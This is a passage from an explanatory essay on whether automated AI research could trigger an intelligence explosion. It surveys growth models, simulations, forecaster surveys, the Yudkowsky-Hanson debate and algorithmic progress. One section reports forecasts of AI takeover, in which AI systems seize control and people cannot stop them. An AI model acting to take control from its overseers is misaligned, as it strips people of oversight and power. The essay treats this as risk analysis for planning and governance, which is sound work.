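Forethought divides the data problem into quantity, quality and coverage. It doesn't expect quantity to matter much in an explosion, because greater efficiency reduces the need for data as well as compute, and a lab can reuse the same data in every experiment.

Data quality is a harder problem. Labs now pay bankers, doctors and other experts to show models how to do their jobs, and build practice environments from software that people have written. These methods draw on skills people already have. Once AI is better than the best experts, no one can demonstrate the next step, so AI must produce better examples itself. It can do this by thinking for much longer about each problem, or by setting problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, though both methods use scarce compute.

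Forethought argues that this would slow an explosion without preventing acceleration, because it lengthens every stage by about the same proportion. If a lab's efficiency would otherwise double in 12 months, then 10, then 8, and self-made data made each step 50 percent longer, the doublings would take 18, 15 and 12 months, so progress would still speed up. But the argument depends on that proportion staying constant. If good data became harder to make as AI moved further beyond human ability, and the steps took 50, 80 and 125 percent longer, every doubling would take 18 months and progress would stop accelerating. Forethought gives no strong reason to rule this out.

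Gaps in data coverage could cause trouble early on. Today's models learned the standard techniques of AI research from a vast number of tutorials, articles and programs written by people. When AI invents a technique, no such material exists for it, and current models learn poorly from a few examples, so an AI that had just caught up with human researchers might fall behind again on its own inventions. It could write the missing tutorials, but models trained only on AI-generated text often do worse than those whose data includes some human writing. Forethought calls this problem the "paradigm tax" and would be surprised if data problems as a whole made an explosion take more than twice as long.

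Its conclusion about the period before full automation is more tentative. The internet has plenty of code but few records of good researchers deciding which projects to drop, so a lab may have to create these records piece by piece.

### The last tenth of the work

Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up as long as some of the work needs a person. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI can do everything except ten days of human decisions. If AI does its share a hundred times as fast as people, the project takes just under 11 days. Even if AI finishes instantly, the ten human days remain, so the project can never go more than ten times as fast.

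The cap rises quickly as AI takes over the remaining human work. It is 20 with five human days left and 100 with one. Automating the last few tasks can therefore matter more than automating all the others, and progress could look modest until shortly before it became very fast. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by Benjamin Jones (2025; not the Jones of the growth equation), builds this into a general model in which AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks.

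A tenfold cap would stop progress from accelerating indefinitely, but AI research would still be fast. Ten years of algorithmic progress at 2.5-fold a year multiplies efficiency by almost 10,000, and a lab at the cap would make that much progress in one year if ideas did not become harder to find. The cap is also somewhat flexible. A lab that lacked a person with the judgement to pick the best of ten proposed experiments could run all ten if it had enough chips.

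Research taste also affects how much a shortage of compute matters. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes taste as a multiplier on compute, because a model that picks the right experiments learns more from the same chips. If one in twenty of a lab's experiments leads to an improvement, and better choices raise that to one in five, the lab finds four times as many improvements with the same hardware.

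*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* takes this idea to its limit, arguing that human taste shows no sign of being close to the best possible, and that an AI with enough taste could infer what it needed from experiments people have already run. Much better taste than humans have may well be possible, but that is little evidence of how quickly AI could develop it. Past experiments may also lack some of the answers. For example, they may contain no trace of a technique that works only in models larger than anyone has trained.

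Current models don't appear to judge research proposals as well as experienced researchers do. Baig, Joren and Benton built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and asked models which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. They estimate that an experienced researcher would get 77 percent right. Leading models scored between about 41 percent, which is no better than guessing, and 60 percent, which Claude Fable 5 scored. A score so close to chance more likely means that a model has trouble telling good proposals from bad ones than that it has better judgement than the experts, though such a model could also lose marks by disagreeing with them.

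Even with perfect judgement, some experiments would have to be done in sequence, which would cause delays. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that automated research will probably still lead to an explosion, but that its timing depends on how quickly technology improves our ability to use so much research effort at once.

### Why a spurt can stall

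A growth spurt, in which AI improves only some of a lab's algorithms, loses force as it goes on. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two processes that are both necessary for training a model. The compute costs of the two add up, so overall efficiency *A* depends on their separate efficiencies *A*₁ and *A*₂:

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

Suppose each process uses 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Doubling *A*₂ cuts the total from 100 units to 75, a 33 percent gain in overall efficiency. Doubling it again cuts the total to 62.5, a further 20 percent gain, and a third doubling adds only 11 percent. The gains shrink even though the AI improves the second process by the same factor each time, because that process accounts for less and less of the total compute.

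This also weakens the feedback loop. At the start, a 1 percent improvement in the second process makes training about 0.5 percent more efficient overall. After three doublings, the same improvement raises efficiency by only 0.11 percent, so it contributes much less to the next AI system. A loop that sustains itself at first can therefore stall, and it will restart only if AI learns to improve the first process too.

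The same thing can happen within a single process if its easy improvements run out. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, though slowly. AI agents are like a short robot that picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches. If *h* is the share of apples within the robot's reach, then

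apples left = *h* · e^(−*H*−*R*) + (1 − *h*) · e^(−*H*)

*H* and *R* are the amounts of human and robot effort, adjusted for how fast each finds apples. The first term covers the lower branches, where people and robots can both pick, and the second covers the upper ones, where only people can.

If the robot can reach 40 percent of the apples on an untouched tree, it will leave at least 60 percent, however long it works. If people have already picked half the apples at every height, the robot can reduce the share left from 50 percent to 30. After that, people remove the same proportion of the remaining apples per unit of effort as before. The robot causes a one-time jump, whereas the usual models of AI research predict a lasting acceleration. Those models describe an algorithm only by its efficiency, so two equally efficient algorithms are identical in them, even if one has many easy improvements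 left and the other has none.

The model also explains why an agent can match a person for a week and then fall behind. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents in March 2026 could contribute the equivalent of one week to one month of professional work on a well-studied problem, but that a second run would not contribute as much.

The NanoGPT speedrun records fit this pattern. In 2024, human researchers contributed Muon, a new optimiser that cut the training time by 21 percent and was later used to train some very large models. Two contributions made with AI systems, a faster library call and a way to combine two chip operations, each saved about 1 percent. However, easier improvements can still be valuable. An AI system called TTT-Discover made a chip program used in predicting protein structures more than 15 percent faster than the best human versions. Its strategy was similar to theirs,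 but it carried it out better.

All these examples date from spring 2026 or earlier, and each new model can find improvements that earlier ones couldn't. If models arrive often enough, the resulting series of jumps could look like smooth progress. The jumps could even become self-sustaining if the improvements found by one model help build a successor with a larger gain in ability than the last one had. This depends on how many improvements are just beyond the current model's ability. Cunningham and Shetty expect few easy ones in the initial training of large models, where every test is slow and expensive, and more in prompts and harnesses, which agents can test cheaply.

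## How fast could an explosion run, and what do forecasters expect?

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate that a lab that fully automated its AI research would have about a 60 percent chance of making at least three years' worth of AI progress in one year, even without new chips. They put the chance of making ten years' worth at about 20 percent. Both figures assume that full automation has already happened and that nobody pauses the work for safety or legal reasons, so they are not estimates of how likely an explosion is overall.

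### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

The simulation starts when AI replaces a lab's human researchers. The lab gets 30 AI researchers of equal ability for each person replaced, and each thinks 30 times as fast, which gives the lab 900 times as much research labour. This assumption may be cautious, because Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run between 2 million and 200 million AI researchers on its current chips if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models.

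Three uncertain quantities largely determine what happens next. The simulation picks a random value for each from the ranges below, calculates the resulting course of progress, and repeats this many times.

| | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research (*r*) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

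The estimate of the initial speed-up comes partly from a survey of five AI researchers. Their answers to a direct question imply software progress about 10 times as fast, while their answers about separate sources of speed, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, imply 28 times. A simple economic model gives 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 times, partly because weaker AI systems would have made some of the easy discoveries before full automation.

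For *r*, they start from the historical estimate for image recognition and adjust it step by step:

| Reason for the adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Labs also improve models after their initial training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger hardware on which to find new algorithms | 1.7 |
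| Returns worsen in the years before full automation | 1.2 |

The result is sensitive to each step. For example, the hardware adjustment depends on two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which looked at a fixed level of ability, found a doubling time of 16 months. Without the hardware adjustment, the result would be about 2.1.

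How far software can improve before it reaches its limits is the most speculative of the three. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a lifetime of human learning takes about 10²⁴ calculations, and they suppose that training the first AI able to automate research will take 10²⁸. Training could then become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. They think it could improve well beyond that, because the brain learns from little data for its size and human experts spend much of their lives learning things irrelevant to their work. They estimate a possible gain of between 10⁶-fold and 10¹⁶-fold, far more than the 700-fold reduction since 2019 in the compute needed to match GPT-2.

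At the median values, software that used to double every three months doubles every 11 days once AI takes over the research. A doubling here means any improvement worth as much as having twice as many AI researchers. If that pace held for a year, the lab would get 32 doublings, or eight years of software progress at the old pace. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and the rest to growing compute, so they count the eight years as four years of AI progress.

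In this median case, most of the speed comes from the initial jump, and the feedback loop adds little. At first, each doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the last. *r* falls as software approaches its limits and drops below 1 about a sixth of the way there, after which progress slows. Fitting ten years of progress into one generally requires distant limits and returns that stay high for a long time.

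Three years of progress would still be a lot. AI took three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, and another three to get to o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. In the simulation, the lab would make a similar advance starting from AI that already matches the best human researchers.

Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation. The chance of fitting three years of AI progress into one year hardly changed, but the chance of fitting in ten years rose from 17 to 32 percent. They think it rose because this version starts earlier, when returns are higher and limits are further away. All versions assume that compute and labour can partly replace each other without any ceiling, which rules out the severe compute shortages that some economists expect.

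### Progress that comes in cycles

The equation behind these simulations treats progress as continuous, so every small gain immediately speeds up the search for the next. If *r* stays above 1 and software has no limit, capability in the equation reaches infinity on a definite date. In practice, a lab has to turn a gain into a working system before the gain can help with research, and Ord showed in August 2026 that this delay changes the mathematics.

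Suppose a system has a capability of 2, and each year it adds the square of its current capability. If the gains feed back continuously, capability becomes infinite after six months. But if each cycle of improvement takes a full year, capability goes from 2 to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and passes 3 million in the fourth year. This is much faster than exponential growth, which would multiply capability by the same factor every year. Capability is still finite on any given date, though, because only a finite number of cycles fit before it.

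Infinite growth therefore requires the generation time to shrink. Ord proves that two conditions are both necessary and sufficient. If *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on are the lengths of successive cycles,

*T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … must be finite,

and the gains in capability from those cycles must add up to more than any finite amount.

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a case that meets both conditions in 1985. He imagined AI taking over the work of making computers faster. Each time computers doubled in speed, the AI researchers running on them would think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in half the time. If the first doubling took two years, the whole endless series would take four:

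2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Ord regards this as an instructive toy model. Real chip progress has needed more and more labour and capital, and factories can't produce a new generation of chips in a few hours.

Capability would become infinite in a finite time only if the cycles shrank fast enough. If they took 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on, with the *n*th taking 12/*n* months, ten cycles would take 35 months and a hundred would take 62. The total time grows without limit, so capability would never become infinite, however much each cycle added. With Solomonoff's halving cycles, it would become infinite in a finite time even if every cycle added the same small amount.

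Generation time, the interval between new systems, is easy to confuse with doubling time. If capability grows 2-fold in one yearly cycle, 4-fold in the next and 16-fold in the one after, its doubling time falls from 12 months to 6 and then 3, but the generation time is still one year.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The fastest loops, such as an agent rewriting its harness, improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research, and the other loops have to wait for training runs or new chips. He therefore finds it plausible that growth would speed up while automation shortened generation times, settle into a very fast exponential once they could get no shorter, and level off as capability neared its limits.

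Davidson and Houlden's median case includes 11-day doublings. Chan and colleagues note that a leading training run can take three months or more, which is long enough for eight such doublings. Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which the lab uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten training, and their results barely changed. But that version lets training runs keep getting shorter as progress accelerates, with no minimum length.

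If a full cycle could never take less than three months, a year would have room for at most four. Davidson and Houlden assume that effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so fitting three years of progress into one would require a thousandfold increase, or 5.6-fold per cycle. Fitting ten years into one would require more than 300-fold per cycle. A minimum cycle time is therefore a much stronger objection to the forecast of ten years' progress in one than to the forecast of three, although a lab could still improve its models between major training runs.

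Ord suggests requiring leading labs to report their generation times. Accelerating growth alone would not show that an explosion was heading towards infinity, since capability could grow 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after without ever reaching infinity. Some measures can become infinite without AI becoming all-powerful. If a system stopped making mistakes on one kind of task, its average time between failures would be infinite, but it might still be bad at everything else.

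None of this makes RSI safe, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would leave society to cope with a decade of progress every year.

### Delay as a speed limit

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, published a related model in September. It centres on a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections:

*R* = χ*a*/σ

Here *a* is how much research productivity rises as AI improves, χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. The effect of an extra improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if *R* is above 1 and fades if *R* is below 1.

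The delay before an improvement starts to help with research doesn't change whether *R* is above 1, but it limits how fast the effect can grow. However many researchers or chips a lab adds, the effect can grow by at most a factor of *R* during each delay. With an *R* of 2 and a delay of six months, the effect can at most quadruple in a year. Cutting the delay to three months would raise the limit to 16-fold. If *R* is only just above 1, growth is so slow at first that it looks like ordinary progress.

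Burtsev also simulated how long AI would take to reach broad human-level ability (AGI) and then superintelligence, changing only the strength of the feedback, *a*.

| Strength of feedback (*a*) | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These figures are illustrations, and Burtsev says they are not forecasts. The 24 years come from surveys of experts, but nobody has measured *a*, and the positions of the two milestones are arbitrary. Still, the strongest feedback cuts the time to AGI by a factor of about five, but cuts the time for the next step by a factor of 160. Two forecasters could therefore agree fairly closely on when AI will match people and still disagree by decades about how long the next step will take.

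### What forecasters have predicted

Published forecasts are hard to compare because some are about the speed of progress, while others are about automation, superintelligence or AI taking control from people.

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey, published in August 2025, of eight specialists in forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in general forecasting contests. Respondents estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median estimate was 20 percent among the specialists and 8 percent among the superforecasters. Effective compute includes extra chips as well as better algorithms, though both groups thought that improvements after initial training were the most likely source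 of a rapid acceleration.

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw a chance of at least 60 percent that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported. He described a system that, when told to "make a better version of yourself", would do so "completely autonomously". Clark thinks the trend will probably speed up, but his forecast would come true even if the successor took a year to build and was only slightly better.

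Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) noted in September that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, had long expected AI to take off fairly gradually. He now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI "in the very near term". Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto in November by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge and people would be powerless to stop them.

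Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He puts the chance of an actual takeover in that time lower, at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The two estimates are consistent, since an AI could be able to overthrow a government without ever trying to.

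Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano, changed his own forecast the same month. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, he said he expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in all fields by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more.

Ege Erdil, who helped estimate *r* from chess and other software, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. But he also saw about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

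### Why they disagree

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because Davidson and Houlden's 60 percent assumes full automation, while METR's panel also had to consider whether AI would reach it in time. Someone who accepted the 60 percent and saw a one-in-three chance of full automation in time would put the chance of a rapid acceleration at about 20 percent, the same as METR's specialists.

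METR's panel came closer to agreement when asked to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The median rose to 20.5 percent among the specialists and 18 percent among the superforecasters. But they still disagreed strongly about the likelihood of extreme consequences, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The specialists' median estimates were above 18 percent for every such event and the superforecasters' were below 0.5 percent. The gap remained even when they were asked to suppose a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The specialists generally took rapid acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were split on that, and they expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit the effects. Because the survey included only 18 people, it is more useful for understanding their arguments than for estimating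 probabilities.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, March 2026) reports a similar split between leading labs and universities, based on interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Researchers at the labs mostly saw a clear path to automation through gradual improvements, while academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough. Twenty of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement. But 16 doubted that growth would be explosive, or named technical constraints that might prevent it, most often a shortage of compute.

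Neither the people at the labs nor the academics are neutral judges. People at the labs said they had repeatedly seen confident predictions of failure turn out wrong. They also work for companies that benefit when investors expect rapid progress, and people who believe in such progress are more likely to join. Academics are used to AI falling short of what was promised, and some said that talk of an intelligence explosion could damage their reputations.

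The interviews are a poor guide to how many researchers hold each view, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people and did not choose them at random. They also defined automated AI research loosely, as systems "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". AI arguably met that definition by the time the results came out. Many participants thought that generating or recognising good ideas would be harder to automate than carrying them out.

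Forecasters also weigh recent evidence differently. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for Patel's change of mind. It shows AI can now do original work at the highest level. But a computer can check a proof, whereas finding out whether a research direction was worth pursuing may take months and a lot of compute. Forecasters who think good judgement will follow quickly from technical skill are likely to expect an explosion sooner than those who think it is a separate problem.

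Forecasts also differ because of the models used to make them. The *Takeoff Forecast* published with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, gave a median date of April 2028 for superintelligence, with a range from June 2027 to after 2100. When the forecasters revised their model that December, their median date for the full automation of coding moved by roughly three to five years. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes this mainly to better modelling of automated research rather than to new evidence. Because a change of method can move a forecast that far, a single date deserves little confidence.

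### The case for planning now

Chan and colleagues argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that governments should prepare even though the evidence is uncertain. Chan's co-authors include Clark, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

By one estimate, progress could become ten times as fast about a year and a half after full automation, so a year's worth of today's progress would take five weeks. In this calculation, efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. Progress reaches the tenfold pace after about nine doublings.

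The estimate leaves out the sudden jump in research labour that full automation would bring, so progress could become that fast sooner. But if each doubling took 93 percent as long as the last, instead of Chan and colleagues' doubtful figure of 76 percent, progress would take about five years to become ten times as fast. They also assume that *r* stays constant and that no other bottleneck appears.

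Their case for acting early doesn't depend on the exact figure. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Laws, inspection systems and international agreements can take years to set up. If governments waited for proof of an explosion, the fastest part might be over before they could respond.

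Defences may also be harder to speed up than threats. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines. A virus then spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time.

Governments' first priority is information, because labs use their most advanced systems internally before anyone outside sees them. Governments could require companies to report the kind of figures Cunningham and colleagues want labs to share, and could have independent experts test systems before labs use them for research. Many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about fixed limits on AI, but almost all favoured some form of transparency.

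Chan and colleagues also want governments to develop ways to slow an explosion, such as limits on how much capability may increase in a given period and procedures for pausing particular work in data centres. They recommend emergency plans, war games, stronger defences against misuse, and safeguards to stop a company or government from using a sudden lead to seize power.

Better reporting would be useful even if no explosion comes, because it would help settle the disputes about compute and the returns to research. Limits on capability, however, could delay medical and scientific benefits, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such powers by holding back every company except its favourite. It therefore makes sense to start collecting information and work out the rules for a slowdown now, but to wait for stronger evidence before deciding whether to use them.

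## Could a single algorithmic insight set it off?

A single insight can greatly improve AI, as the transformer did in 2017, but a large improvement isn't enough to start an explosion. If each round of self-improvement yields less than the last, a lab that suddenly becomes ten times as efficient gets further ahead but still slows down. An insight could start an explosion if it raised the yield of every later round, or if it removed the last step that depends on people. Whether anyone will find such an insight is one of the oldest disputes about self-improving AI.

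### Yudkowsky's case for a decisive insight

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts how quickly AI could improve itself. Hanson expected gradual progress spread across many groups. Yudkowsky thought one project could pull far ahead of the others, perhaps because of an insight that only it had.

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky defined an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Calculus is an example, because anyone who knows it can use the same few methods on many problems. He thought programmers with insights into intelligence might gain a sudden advantage over programmers without them. But he also observed that nobody can repeat Newton's steps and get a calculus twice as powerful, so one great insight doesn't guarantee another.

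Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942, to show how a small step can have a large effect. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. If each split leads to 0.9994 further splits on average, the chain reaction cannot sustain itself. Fermi's reactor reached 1.0006, and its radiation doubled every two minutes until he shut it down 28 minutes later. A modest insight might take a self-improving AI across a similar threshold, like the one in Burtsev's model.

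The reactor also shows that crossing a threshold can be slow. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. Yudkowsky notes that if the immediate neutrons alone had brought the figure to 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. AI research also has long delays, such as months-long training runs.

Yudkowsky argued in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) that a closed loop of self-improvement should either fade quickly or "go FOOM" (explode), because staying in between would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns. A reader objected that a growth rate can take any value and that no line separates fast from slow. The standard growth equation supports this objection. If the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, ten doublings take seven years when the returns to research are 0.8, and just under four years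 when they are 1.2. People could follow either pace, even though these returns are clearly on opposite sides of the threshold of 1.

Yudkowsky also argued from evolution. Humans share about 95 percent of their DNA with chimpanzees but can do vastly more, which he took as only a light suggestion that general intelligence may become much more powerful once the last part is in place. Paul Christiano replied in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI developers try to make every system useful. He argued that developers are therefore likely to build the intermediate systems that evolution skipped.

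In Yudkowsky's most extreme scenario, the first AI to take off owes its success to "a basic algorithmic improvement that hasn't been shared". The scenario also assumes that there are few leading projects, that they keep their research secret, and that their AI designs differ too much for one project to easily use another's improvements. A rival seven days behind could then lose any chance of catching up. He thought that very high returns to self-improvement would produce a single winner even if some of these conditions didn't hold.

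The assumption that AI designs would be incompatible has held up poorly. Nearly all leading language models now use the transformer, so an improvement to one will often work in another. By 2013, Yudkowsky had already moved partly towards Hanson's view on this point, because chess programs had improved faster once their developers shared code.

He was also more cautious about any particular discovery than his scenario may suggest. AI designs had kept improving without an explosion, so he gave the next advance much less than a 50 percent chance of causing one. He thought it far more likely that some advance eventually would.

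### Hanson and Christiano's case for many small advances

Hanson compared AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In his view, as Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes it, many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries, and each invention makes others possible. For example, gears led to steam engines, which led to railways.

Hanson's main evidence is the record of innovation in general. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports his view that progress is not "lumpy" in any academic field when measured by how often researchers cite each paper. He thinks most innovation consists of many small advances, with occasional bigger ones. Hanson told the podcast Manifold that every innovation is "a few elegant ideas and lots of messy details", and that it doesn't work until somebody sorts out the details.

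Hanson's essay *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) lists three things that would have to happen together for one project to take over through a decisive insight: a very lumpy advance, a technology that broadly improves abilities, and a powerful technology that one project keeps secret for a long time. He considers each quite rare. If each had a one in ten chance and they were independent, the chance of all three occurring together would be one in a thousand. But as a reader of the essay replied, they are not independent, because an AI able to improve itself could produce both a large jump and broad abilities.

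A comment on Yudkowsky's *Recursion Magic* (2008) raises another objection. Many past innovations let people deliberately change things they had previously just inherited, and each made further growth easier, yet the rate of growth has changed only very rarely. Yudkowsky answers that farming, science and computers never let people enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve its own thinking directly.

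Hanson's general evidence is useful, but it may be a poor guide to AI. In the same conversation with AI Impacts, he said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and that the current boom looked no different from earlier ones. Given the progress since then, that timeline looks much too long.

Christiano reached a similar conclusion by thinking about competition between developers. He argued that before anyone has an AI that is excellent at improving AI, people will already be using one that is mediocre at it. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Growth would still be extraordinarily fast, but people would have warning.

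He also thinks a large and easy gain is unlikely to go unused until the last moment. If running AI faster makes up for poor judgement, developers will run it faster as soon as they can, while its judgement is still poor. The benefit then arrives before human-level AI rather than all at once afterwards. The same applies to making copies or using more chips. A sudden jump would require an important ingredient that nobody could add earlier.

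### Byrnes's missing algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain in order to make future AI safe, thinks such an ingredient exists. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers have yet to find and that language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, the outer part of the brain, which repeats roughly the same structure about 100 million times. The instructions for building a brain fit in a fairly small genome, and that one design, without modification, was enough for people to invent farming, science and rockets.

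Byrnes expects an AI based on this algorithm to look unimpressive at first and then improve very quickly. He thinks that once it showed any sign of human-level intelligence, researchers would need between zero and 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence. By his reading, *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same step. He thinks the change would take two years at most, and that training such an AI to human level might need only one gaming graphics card.

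A language model gets much of its ability by imitating human writing. Imitation takes it a long way quickly but helps less beyond human knowledge. Byrnes compares the AI he expects to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human player, but very little more to get it far beyond that.

This argument describes a route to a capability explosion that doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement. Byrnes thinks a human discovery would cause most of the sudden jump before the new AI was good enough to do excellent AI research. Self-improvement would only shorten the last part of the jump.

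He argues that a valuable idea can stay undiscovered for a long time, which is a reasonable answer to the objection that somebody would already have found such an algorithm. People took surprisingly long to put wheels on suitcases, and the original Bitcoin could have appeared years earlier. In 2025 he also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that was still unsolved despite a $1 million prize. He expected people to find the new algorithm, using language models only as research tools, much like a search engine. If AI did most of the work of finding it, the discovery would be part of a gradual feedback loop after all.

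His estimate of 30 person-years is much harder to defend, because a simple idea can take a lot of work to use well. The central ideas of a modern language model would fit in a short guide, but labs needed years of research to get from those ideas to current systems. Developers might also combine a new algorithm with existing language models, or train it partly on human writing, so that it became useful sooner and improved more gradually.

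Other readers questioned whether a better algorithm is what current AI lacks. One commenter in the discussion of *Foom and Doom 1* pointed out that several newer network designs, including Mamba and xLSTM, match the transformer but don't substantially beat it. This could mean that network design isn't the main limit or, as another reader replied, that all these designs share the limits of one general approach.

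Cheaper chips make a new approach more likely. A commenter estimated that about 3 × 10²³ calculations, perhaps as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. Far more groups will then be able to test whether a machine can learn as efficiently as a person. The commenter did not think this alone should raise the chance of success within ten years above about 25 percent.

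### How much of past progress came from a few ideas?

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models improved through a few big steps or many small ones. They tried to identify which changes produced the roughly 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency that an earlier study had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

They first took a small modern transformer and replaced its newer parts with older ones, one at a time. After each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most of the newer parts each saved less than half of the compute. All the improvements together, including the switch to the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

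For changes that were too hard to test this way, the team used published estimates of the gains from better data, better ways of dividing text into pieces, and "mixture of experts", a design in which each piece of text uses only part of the network. These estimates raised the total to about 76-fold, which still left a 290-fold gap.

The researchers found most of the missing gain when they trained models of different sizes. They compared transformers with LSTMs, the leading network design before 2017. An LSTM reads text in order and carries forward a summary of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back directly at any earlier word in its input. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2017 gives a gap of about 77-fold.

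The table shows the results of extending the trends to the typical training scale of 2023. The shares count doublings, so a 4-fold gain counts twice as much as a 2-fold one.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
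| All changes together | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

The second change corrected a mistake about how to divide compute between model size and training text. With a fixed amount of compute, a lab can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule that made models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed in 2022 that model size and data should grow at the same rate. The corrected rule took two years to find, although it fits in one sentence. Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (2026) that the mistake made little difference until training runs became very large, and that finding it required many expensive runs.

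### Why the gains grew with scale

Adding compute reduces a transformer's errors faster than an LSTM's. Suppose ten times the compute removes 20 percent of the transformer's avoidable error but only 15 percent of the LSTM's. If the two perform equally well with the same compute, and the transformer then gets a thousand times more, the LSTM needs about 13 times as much compute as the transformer to match it. After another thousandfold increase, the LSTM needs more than 170 times as much, even though neither design has changed.

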